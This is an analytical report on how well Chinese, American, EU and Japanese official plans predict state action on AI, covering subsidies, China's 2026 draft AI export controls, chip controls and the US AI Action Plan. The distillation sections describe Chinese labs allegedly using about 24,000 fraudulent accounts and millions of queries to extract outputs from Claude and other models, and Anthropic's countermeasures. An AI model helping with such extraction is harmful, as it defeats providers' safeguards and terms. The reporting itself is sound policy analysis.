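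The State Council wanted world-leading "backbone enterprises" but named none. In November 2017 the science ministry chose the first national champions: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Nine years later, American agencies listed six Chinese companies that they accuse of copying American models. Alibaba is the only one of the four champions on the list. The other five, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, did not exist in 2017. The six companies make China's best-known models, though the list is not a ranking. Someone who relied on the plan and the choice of champions would have picked the right industry but mostly the wrong companies.

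The drafters were more accurate about China's weaknesses. They wrote that the country lacked major original results in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. In September 2026 a Chinese analyst quoted by People's Daily Online still listed lithography machines, chip-design software and high-end materials as the industry's weak points. A plan's list of gaps may therefore be a better guide to where money will go than its list of ambitions, because officials have less reason to exaggerate the gaps.

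### From "AI Plus" to the sector plans

The next major signal was the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion, released on 26 August 2025, which focuses on using AI rather than inventing it. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

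On 1 December 2026 another report in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) series cited planning commission data that put AI's penetration rate in key industries above 80%. This does not show that the 2027 target was met a year early, because the target covers devices and agents while the commission's figure covers industries, and a factory may count as penetrated if it uses AI for one inspection camera. In November a researcher at a State Council think tank said that data requirements, reliability and cost still make it hard to use AI at scale in manufacturing, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

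The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, has a part on digital technology and AI but sets no target for AI itself. The closest target is for the core digital economy, which is meant to rise from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence. In the brief mention, as Euclera translates it, the drafters want to explore "pathways towards general AI" while promoting many other kinds of AI.

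MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes "extraordinary measures" in support of AI and quantum technology. In Euclera's translation, the phrase is "unconventional measures", and the plan applies it to chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The next passage covers AI in milder language. The plan's eight strategic emerging industries include AI only as part of information technology and robotics. Coders would therefore record a weak designation for AI if they used only the lists of industries, but a very strong one if they counted the pages on AI.

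The drafters also promise a national list of critical and emerging technologies. If officials publish it, forecasters would have a dated record of which technologies the government has designated.

Ministries added numbers to the plan in the autumn:

| Date (2026) | Text or announcement | Quantity for 2030 | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Electronics manufacturing plan | Revenue above 30 trillion yuan; research spending at 3.5% of revenue | About 20 trillion yuan |
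| Late September | Science ministry's projects, including "AI scientist" platforms | None | None |
| 3 November | Planning commission on six pillar industries, including chips and robotics | Output above 10 trillion yuan | Nearly 6 trillion yuan in 2025 |

The electronics revenue target is modest. Revenue rose by 18.5% in the first half of 2026, and if it grows at that pace for the whole year, growth of about 6% a year afterwards would meet the target. China's chip exports nearly doubled in the first seven months of the year to $216 billion, and Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) links the increase to world demand for AI hardware. A forecaster could give the revenue target a probability of 85% or more, mostly because of the boom rather than because it is an official target.

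### What the state paid for

The 2017 plan called for officials to draw on existing money and let the market lead, and did not promise a new fund. A national AI fund followed seven and a half years later, with money from the third round of the chip fund. The table compares that fund and later measures with the two more recent texts.

| Measure | Date | Amount | Compared with "AI Plus" (August 2025) | Compared with the 15th plan (March 2026) |
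|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | January 2025 | About 60 billion yuan | 7 months before | 14 months before |
| Shanghai's vouchers for computing | July 2025 | 600 million yuan | 1 month before | 8 months before |
| Cheaper power in some provinces for data centres with Chinese chips | Reported November 2025 | Up to half off the bill | 3 months after | 4 months before |
| Order to state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips | Reported November 2025 | None | 3 months after | 4 months before |
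| National venture capital fund | December 2025 | 100 billion yuan | 4 months after | 3 months before |

Every measure in the table came before the legislature approved the 15th plan in March. The plan encourages governments to buy computing services and encourages pairing data centres with green electricity, but officials were already subsidising both computing and power. On AI subsidies, it mostly described current practice. "AI Plus" was a better guide to policy, since three measures followed within four months, but it gave no figure for any of them. The power discounts and the chip order became public through news reports, so a forecaster who waited for official texts would have missed both.

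The US-China Business Council reports that at least 70% of the venture capital fund's money must go to seed and start-up companies, which can be in any of the emerging and future industries, not only AI. It also reports that local governments' investment in data centres increased tenfold in two years, to 24.7 billion yuan in 2025, although operators use only an estimated 20% to 30% of the capacity. If operators reached the official target of 60%, they could at least double the computing in use without building anything.

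The planners responded by calling for capacity to be pooled in a national network, run largely by state-owned companies. One of them, China Telecom, plans to spend 26% more on AI computing in 2026. So a forecaster who reads "computing infrastructure" in the plan and predicts more local spending could be wrong about who will pay. Provinces and cities may spend less while state telecoms companies spend more, and only the local spending would appear in a government budget.

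The five-year plan calls only for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, and the electronics plan supports clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but neither plan yet gives a sum for them. Under a separate "AI + Manufacturing" initiative, officials are to select 1,000 benchmark companies, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. That goal is easy to check and almost certain to be met, because officials choose the companies.

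### Theft and copying

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He had copied the files in 2022 and 2023 while involved with two Chinese start-ups, one of them his own. Under American law, economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, but the government need not have asked for it. Prosecutors cited Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which shows that he hoped for official support but not that an official asked him to steal the files.

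American AI companies also accuse former employees of taking secrets to American rivals. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets before a move to OpenAI. Employees in many industries take files when they change jobs, and a forecaster should allow for that before attributing a theft to a government plan.

Most of the accusations in 2026 were about distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can do this without breaking into anything, by opening accounts, sending a very large number of questions and keeping the replies. Developers everywhere distil models, often their own, but American companies forbid customers to build rivals this way and don't sell access in China.

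Suspicion of Chinese companies goes back to 2024. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers that year saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek and others used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood's written testimony. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it also accused operators linked to Alibaba, which had not responded to a request for comment when the Global Times published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

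In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers objected that he had given no evidence, and some pointed to original techniques in Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3 (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

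On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency alleged in a joint advisory that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models and that DeepSeek had used versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). At the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

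Anthropic published its own counts in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports them for periods of different lengths, so daily rates are easier to compare. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, DeepSeek 0.9 million and Moonshot 0.25 million. These figures come from the accuser and measure questions sent. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much the answers improved their models.

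Beijing has denied the charge and made a similar one against American companies. On 27 July, a few days after Washington threatened sanctions, it accused them of training their models on Chinese examples (The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026)). On 9 September the commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The complaint of a double standard has some merit, because authors and publishers are suing American developers for training on their work without permission, but it doesn't address the allegations about false accounts.

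### Whose act was it?

Reports often fail to distinguish the Chinese government from Chinese companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) begins with "China-backed actors", but later says that the April White House memo accused "mostly China-based actors". The September advisory is the fullest official account. According to CyberScoop's summary, Beijing tacitly encouraged the copying but did not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) says the government was likely aware of it.

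The Chinese government provides the funds and vouchers and issued the chip order. On the public evidence, though, companies carry out the distillation, so it would not count as state espionage. The distinction is not entirely clear, because city governments have bought stakes in Z.AI, and a company that expects official approval may not need an order.

The companies would also have a reason to distill American models without a national plan, because distillation lowers the cost of research, computing and electricity, according to the advisory. AI had been a national priority for seven years before the alleged campaigns began in late 2024. During those years, American companies started selling access to models worth copying, and Washington restricted China's supply of advanced chips. Those two changes explain the timing much better than the 2017 plan does. Nobody has counted distillation by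 companies in countries without an AI plan, so there is no way to calculate how much more common it is in countries that have one.

A forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded. American companies and officials made at least seven public accusations of distillation between February and September 2026. Several covered the same campaigns, but a forecaster could still give 97% or more to another accusation in 2027. The probability should be far lower if the question requires evidence that Beijing ordered the distillation, because even American intelligence agencies have not alleged that.

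### Chips, batteries or neither

China depends on foreign technology for AI, as it does for semiconductors. Chinese developers want more advanced chips than they can easily buy, and in May 2026 the United States extended its licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. The state has responded much as it did for semiconductors, with a national fund and pressure to buy Chinese products. A few foreign companies lead in AI models, and entry is expensive. Blaugher and colleagues found that Made in China 2025 fell short under those conditions.

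China's AI model companies look more like its battery makers. They are mostly private and compete fiercely on price, and their industry passed its official target years early. Local governments have overbuilt data centres as they overbuilt factories. But Chinese chatbots gained users without the purchase subsidies that electric cars had. And unlike with batteries, China doesn't dominate an input for AI that other countries need.

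A forecaster should therefore treat chips and data centres separately from models. For chips and data centres, China's record in semiconductors suggests steady government funding and missed technical goals. For models, it makes more sense to expect fast growth, unpredictable winners and company decisions that no plan describes.

Access to American models could change the second forecast. Blaugher and colleagues found that China did well where foreign firms shared their technology, and distillation has a similar effect without the owner's consent. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Other companies may be less willing to inconvenience customers, a trade-off that Toner (2026) described to the Senate in April. If copying matters as much as the American agencies believe,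 and the other companies follow Anthropic, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones during 2027. If the gap stays the same, the Chinese companies' own research probably explains more of their progress than their accusers believe.

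## China's controls on AI technology leaving the country

American companies accuse Chinese developers of taking AI technology out of the United States. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed rules on AI technology leaving China. The proposal is a useful test of forecasting state action from official texts, because earlier texts suggested different outcomes.

### The technology export catalogue

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The commerce and science ministries revise it together. Nobody may export the prohibited technologies, and exporting the restricted ones requires a licence. Under regulations that also date from 2001, a company must get preliminary approval before it negotiates seriously with a foreign buyer, and then the licence after the two sides sign a contract.

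The catalogue covers designs, production methods and source code, but not the goods that companies make with them. A Chinese battery maker therefore doesn't need a catalogue licence to ship cells to Europe, but may need one to teach a European partner how to make cathodes. Technologies with military uses fall under the separate dual-use controls, according to the ministry's notice completing the last revision, *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025).

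To revise the catalogue, the ministries publish a draft, take comments for about a month and later issue a final notice. The 2025 notice took effect on the day they published it.

| Revision | Draft | Final | Lag | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Unclear | 28 August 2020 | Unclear | Recommendation algorithms and other software |
| 2023 | 30 December 2022 | 21 December 2023 | 356 days | Rare-earth magnet technology |
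| 2025 | 2 January 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 194 days | Battery cathode technology |
| 2026 | 16 October 2026 | None by 5 December | 50 days so far | AI, solar and biomedical technology |

Revisions also remove entries. The 2025 draft dropped controls on some traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

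The 2020 revision is the closest precedent for AI. On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to take effect in 45 days, and pressed the company to sell the app's American business. On 28 August the Chinese ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok together with the algorithm that chooses its videos. The commerce ministry repeated this requirement in March 2023, when Washington again pressed for a sale.

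If the October 2026 draft takes as long to finalise as the last two did, the final catalogue will appear between 28 April and 7 October 2027. Two cases are too few to justify a narrower range. The ministries have less reason to hurry this time, because they introduced an interim rule along with the draft.

### The draft of October 2026

The commerce ministry's notice (2026) covers 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries propose to prohibit 14 of them and restrict the other 26. An annex contains the technical thresholds, and Rong Zhihui's article for a Chinese magazine, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), goes through the main ones for AI.

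| AI technology | Proposed treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Prohibited | Developers trained them on China's "core data" |
| AI agents | Prohibited | High performance, and mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Programs that write and mutate malicious code | Prohibited | AI drives the process |
| Large models | Restricted | Any one of: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, a place in the world's top ten, or training on "important data" |
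| AI agents | Restricted | Any one of: splitting a task into 20 or more steps, coordinating 60 or more agents, or using 200 or more outside tools, each with minimum success rates |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | 10,000 or more accelerator chips, with further tests for the technology that links them |
| Chip design | Restricted | Advanced designs, such as those for 14-nanometre production or finer |

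Chinese law defines "core data" as information that bears on national security and the most vital parts of the economy. "Important data" is one grade lower, so training on it would lead to a licence requirement instead of a ban.

Rong names three models with more than two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks among the world's top ten. The draft doesn't cover the versions of the Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek models that anyone can already download. ERNIE 5.0 is the most exposed of the four to the draft's controls because Baidu has kept it closed.

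As developers train larger models, the 10^26-operation threshold will cover more of them without a new notice. The top-ten test can cover at most ten models at a time, but which ones depends on the ranking officials use.

The commerce ministry distinguishes between the ways a foreign customer can access a Chinese model, mainly by whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Its spokesperson explained the distinctions in a Q&A published by Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

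- Use through an app, a website or a programming interface falls outside the controls, even if the model behind it is a restricted one. So does a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device.
- Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, also falls outside them.
- New open releases would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as practically immediate. The same applies to data centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad.
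- Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would need an ordinary licence.

Under the draft, the licence would be automatic, but Moonshot would still have to file before publishing a new model above the threshold. This would give officials advance notice of the release and a procedure they could later make slower or stricter. The ministry presents the arrangement as support for open source, and for now that description seems fair.

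The interim rule took effect on 16 October and applies until the final catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must register the buyer, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The rule covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases in which the technology comes under foreign ownership or control. It also covers exports that were already under way when it took effect.

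Registration alone is not an export restriction, because it neither blocks a transfer nor makes it depend on a licence. On 5 December 2026, a forecasting question on whether China had restricted exports of its AI models would therefore resolve as no, at least for the October measures. A question on whether China had proposed to restrict them would have resolved as yes on 16 October.

### The first weeks of registration

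On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market to the company.

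Two registrations within six days suggest that the procedure is quick. But the news came from a state-linked account that was trying to reassure foreign users and would be unlikely to announce that a company was stuck. The other early evidence also suggests a quick procedure. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not announced a final version by early December.

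### Manus

The draft followed a dispute over Manus, an AI agent that attracted wide attention in spring 2025. Its developers built it in China, then moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

Rong says several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning commission's office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

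China's officials prevailed in the Manus case, but they had to use investment rules against a company that had already left China, and they acted only after a buyer had appeared. Two later measures would let them act sooner. The State Council's rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong says they govern what companies do, including where they move their people and shares, while the catalogue defines which technologies matter. The October registration rule then covered cases where control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, which closely matches the Manus sale.

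Researchers at Fudan University's development institute had criticised the company's route as "bathing-style" expansion, in which a business washes off its Chinese origins before selling itself. Rong says the case played an important part in turning China's AI export policy into lasting rules. The draft's wording and timing support this claim for AI agents, but the Manus case can't explain why the draft also covers polysilicon and gene therapy.

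### Routine work or a reply to Washington

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, region or entity, and that the other major economies also have export controls. It justifies the AI controls on safety grounds, saying that criminals or hostile groups could use malicious-code tools against infrastructure and government systems, and that Beijing wants AI to stay under human control.

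Some of the evidence fits this account. The ministries have revised the catalogue about every two years since 2020, and this draft covers three industries, not only the one in which China competes most visibly with the United States. The claim to follow international practice also has some substance. A US rule issued in January 2025 on exporting the trained parameters of AI models used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also exempted open-weight models. The United States withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

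But the interim registration rule is unusual, since the last two drafts had none. Chinese state media didn't treat the draft as routine either. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) called it a "clear signal" of China's resolve to protect its security and core technologies. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) saw it as partly routine. They said China used to be mainly a buyer of foreign technology but now also sells its own, so it needs to update its controls regularly to keep core technology from flowing out.

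Foreign observers put more weight on rivalry. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as the latest attempt to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. In PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees the move as a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements on AI, robotics and telecoms. According to the same report, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, but the department later lifted the restriction.

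Retaliation for the American accusations of distillation is a less convincing motive. The Financial Times reported on 21 July that the commerce ministry was already consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about limiting transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The American advisory, which Beijing answered on 9 September with a promise of countermeasures, therefore can't have started the work, although it may have affected the timing. The draft would also be a weak form of retaliation, because Americans could still use Chinese models online or download the open ones.

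The accounts lead to different forecasts of the next revision. If revisions to the catalogue are routine, the next draft should come around the end of 2028. If officials mainly want to stop technology from leaking, a forecaster should watch for foreign offers to buy Chinese AI companies. If the draft was a reply to Washington, the next one depends on what Washington does.

### What a forecaster could have known

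The table lists the main signals before October 2026 and the direction in which each one pointed.

| Date | Text or event | Pointed towards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The national AI plan makes open source one of its basic principles | Open release |
| August 2020 | The catalogue adds recommendation algorithms | Control |
| August 2025 | The "AI Plus" opinion supports open-source communities | Open release |
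| March 2026 | The 15th Five-Year Plan pairs development with security and promises a list of critical technologies | Control, weakly |
| April 2026 | The planning commission prohibits Meta's purchase of Manus | Control |
| 1 July 2026 | The outbound investment rules take effect | Control |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping calls for open source and sharing at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Open release |
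| 21 July 2026 | The Financial Times reports the ministry's consultations | Control |

Plans and speeches mostly favoured open release, while legal acts favoured control. In October Beijing did both, proposing to control who can own or install its most advanced models while letting developers go on publishing them. A forecaster would have needed two questions to capture that:

1. Between 12 March 2026, when the legislature approved the five-year plan, and 31 December, will the ministries publish a draft or final catalogue with a new AI entry?
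2. By 31 December, will a rule be in force that stops Chinese developers from publishing the parameters of their leading models?

The first came true on 16 October. The second had not happened by early December, and with weeks left it almost certainly won't.

Someone who had read only the planning documents would have given the first question a low probability. If controls on AI, designated in 2017, followed the same 13-year lag as those on rare earths and batteries, they would come in around 2030. The plans also praise openness. A probability of 5% for each question would have been reasonable.

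Past revisions suggest a higher figure for the first question. The ministries had begun about one revision every two years since 2020, so the chance of a new one in the nine and a half months to the end of December was about a third. Only one of the three revisions, the one in 2020, had added AI technology, so the chance of a new revision that added it was about 11%.

The Manus ban should then have raised the estimate. Suppose a forecaster judged that such a ban was three times as likely when officials were moving towards AI export controls as when they weren't. Multiplying the odds by three raises the estimate from 11% to about 27%. If the July report of consultations multiplies the odds by another five, the estimate rises to about 65%.

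The table gives the Brier scores, assuming that someone who relied only on precedents and Manus would also have given a ban on open release a 25% chance, since Beijing had just blocked a sale.

| Basis of the forecast | New AI entry (happened) | Ban on open release (had not happened) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans alone | 5% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Precedents and Manus | 27% | 25% | 0.30 |
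| Precedents and Manus for the first question, plans for the second | 27% | 5% | 0.27 |
| The same, with the July report | 65% | 5% | 0.06 |

Anyone who chooses these factors after October 2026 knows the answer, so the exact scores mean little, but the ranking is more reliable. The July news report helped far more than any plan because it described the rule that officials were preparing. The plans helped only with the second question, where they correctly suggested that Beijing would not give up open release.

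The Manus case may also have mattered less than the calculation implies. The three earlier rounds began 28 and 24 months apart, counting the 2020 revision from its final notice because its draft date is unclear. The same spacing after January 2025 would have put the next draft between January and May 2027. It came after 21 months, only slightly early, so a revision of the catalogue may well have been due anyway. The Manus case explains the inclusion of agents better than it explains the date.

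Government plans did not show when Beijing would restrict AI exports, partly because it controls goods and technology for different reasons. It restricts goods such as rare earths when other countries depend on them, and China needs years of market dominance to create that dependence. It can restrict a technology as soon as a foreign buyer wants it, and China did not dominate AI when Beijing acted in 2020 and 2026. With TikTok and Manus, the warning sign was an American attempt to acquire a Chinese company's software. But people remember these two cases because Beijing intervened. Nobody has published a list of Chinese AI companies that foreigners bought without any reaction from Beijing, and with such a list the warning sign might look less reliable.

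The solar entries in the same draft followed the slower pattern. Sixteen years after China's planners designated solar power, the ministries proposed to prohibit exports of production technology for perovskite and tandem modules, two newer and more efficient designs. The draft would also restrict exports of some methods for making polysilicon, wafers and cells, but not exports of finished panels, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). A forecaster who combined the 2010 list with China's share of world production could have identified solar technology as a likely candidate for controls years in advance, but could not have predicted the year.

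## The United States, the European Union and Japan

The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, so the officials who write a five-year plan can expect the same party to be in charge when it ends. Officials in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo answer to elected leaders who may lose office partway through a programme. If such changes of leadership make official texts less reliable, lists and laws from the United States, the European Union and Japan should predict state action less well than Chinese ones.

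### The American lists

The White House first published a list of critical and emerging technologies in October 2020 and revised it in 2022 and 2024. Each version names 18 to 20 fields, including AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and robotics. In the 2022 version, the White House warned readers not to treat the list as a set of priorities for policy or funding. Forecasters should heed this warning because almost any new export control or subsidy falls under one of the headings, but so do many technologies that the government has left alone.

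The US Geological Survey's critical minerals list grew from 35 minerals in 2018 to 50 in 2022 and 60 in 2025. The list was a poor guide to tariffs. When President Trump announced tariffs on most imports in April 2025, he exempted many of the listed minerals because American manufacturers need to import them. That August he put a 50% tariff on copper products, three months before the Survey added copper to the list.

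The minerals list predicted state shareholdings better. In 2025 the government agreed to take stakes in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and in Lithium Americas. Both companies' minerals had been on the list since 2018. But for most listed minerals, the government still held no stake in any company at the end of 2025. It also took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some company decisions, although steel is on neither list.

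### Two laws from August 2022

Laws that came with money did better. The CHIPS Act, which Biden signed on 9 August 2022, provided about $52 billion for chip factories and research. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed contracts for more than $33 billion in grants. Trump called the act "horrible" and asked Congress to scrap it, but in July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%.

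A month later the government took about 10% of Intel, paying mostly with grants the company had won under the act but not yet received. Someone who read the law in 2022 could have predicted that Intel would get public money but, as with Chinese subsidies, not what form it would take.

The Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed a week after the CHIPS Act, offered buyers of electric cars tax credits until 2032, but Congress ended them as of 30 September 2025. No Republican senator had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, whereas 17 had voted for the CHIPS Act. Support from both parties doesn't guarantee that a policy will last, though. In February 2025 the Trump administration froze, and later released, money for car chargers from an infrastructure law that 19 Republican senators had voted for.

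### Sullivan's speech and the chip controls

On 16 September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later, on 7 October (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022), the Commerce Department announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China.

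The controls covered advanced chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. They also restricted the help that American citizens and green-card holders could give to some Chinese chip factories. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called Sullivan an architect of the controls. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer interviewed in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, called the speech "a transformational document".

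But Sullivan named three families of technology as national security imperatives, and his speech was a less accurate guide to policy on the other two, biotechnology and clean energy. In January 2025, 28 months after the speech, biotechnology got narrow export controls on some laboratory equipment. Clean energy got no comparable controls, and Congress cut its subsidies in 2025. The passage on export controls was a better guide by itself, because chips were its only example.

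The speech also followed earlier signals. In late August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required licences to sell its best AI chips to China. On 12 September Reuters reported that the Commerce Department planned to broaden such limits the following month. Rhodium Group's *Running Target* treated the speech and other moves that September as a strategy taking shape. As with China's AI export draft in 2026, a news report described the coming rule, and the speech explained the thinking behind it. ISDP (2023) traces that thinking to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, passed in Trump's first term.

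Since then American chip policy has moved in both directions.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, December 2024 | Biden's officials extend the controls to more chips, machines and memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule requires licences for chips worldwide and for some models' trained parameters | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's officials stop enforcing that rule | Looser |
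| April to August 2025 | They block Nvidia's H20 chip, then allow it in return for 15% of the revenue | Tighter, then looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share | Looser |
| May 2026 | Licence requirement covers Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Tighter |
| November 2026 | New rule covers remote use of chips | Tighter |

The H200 decision came close to the approach Sullivan had rejected, since it let China buy chips about one generation behind the best. The rule of 19 November 2026 instead tightened controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule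 also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which officials had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. During that time, a forecaster who relied on the published regulations would have thought the AI Diffusion Rule still applied.

According to BIS (2026), the announcement by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Forecasters who follow only the bureau's statements may therefore overlook the offices that write its rules.

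### Scoring the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, expected agencies to carry it out in six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. After 13 months, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked 103 recommendations against the public record and found 7 complete, 54 partly carried out, 9 in progress and 33 that outsiders could not verify.

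A forecaster who gave every recommendation an 80% chance would have a Brier score of 0.60 if only completed items count, and 0.23 if any visible progress counts. The number of items is uncertain, since GovCIO's *One Year Later* says the same plan has more than 90 actions.

The table gives scores for eleven of the plan's recommendations and principles, as worded in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The scores are based mostly on the Wilson Center's findings.

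| What the plan called for | What had happened by late August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the public which federal rules hold AI back | The White House science office did so in September 2025 | Carried out |
| Publish evaluations of Chinese models | A Commerce Department centre tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot | Carried out |
| Build a toolbox for buying AI | Agencies can buy through it | Carried out |
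| Export complete packages of American AI to allies | 78 applications, no packages publicly chosen | Begun |
| Speed up permits for all eligible data centres | Two projects admitted | Begun |
| Open federal land to data centres | Four sites chosen in the first round | Begun |
| Write standards for high-security data centres | A first draft | Begun |
| Help create a financial market for computing | No federal market; private firms started their own plans | No sign of it |
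| Enforce screening of DNA orders | No new government-wide enforcement | No sign of it |
| Leave states free to pass prudent AI laws | A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Partly contradicted |
| Supply allies with American models | In June 2026 the government cut off foreign access to two of the strongest | Contradicted for 18 days |

No official seems to have announced that a recommendation was dropped. Any abandoned items are probably among the 33 that nobody could check.

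Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and worst on those that required money from Congress, construction or another government's agreement. Some of the successes might have happened without the plan. The Energy Department, for example, had identified 16 possible data-centre sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out. Nobody has counted how many similar AI projects agencies started without a recommendation, so we can't calculate how much a recommendation raised the chance of a project.

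### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

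The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to limit chip sales to China, according to Just Security. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

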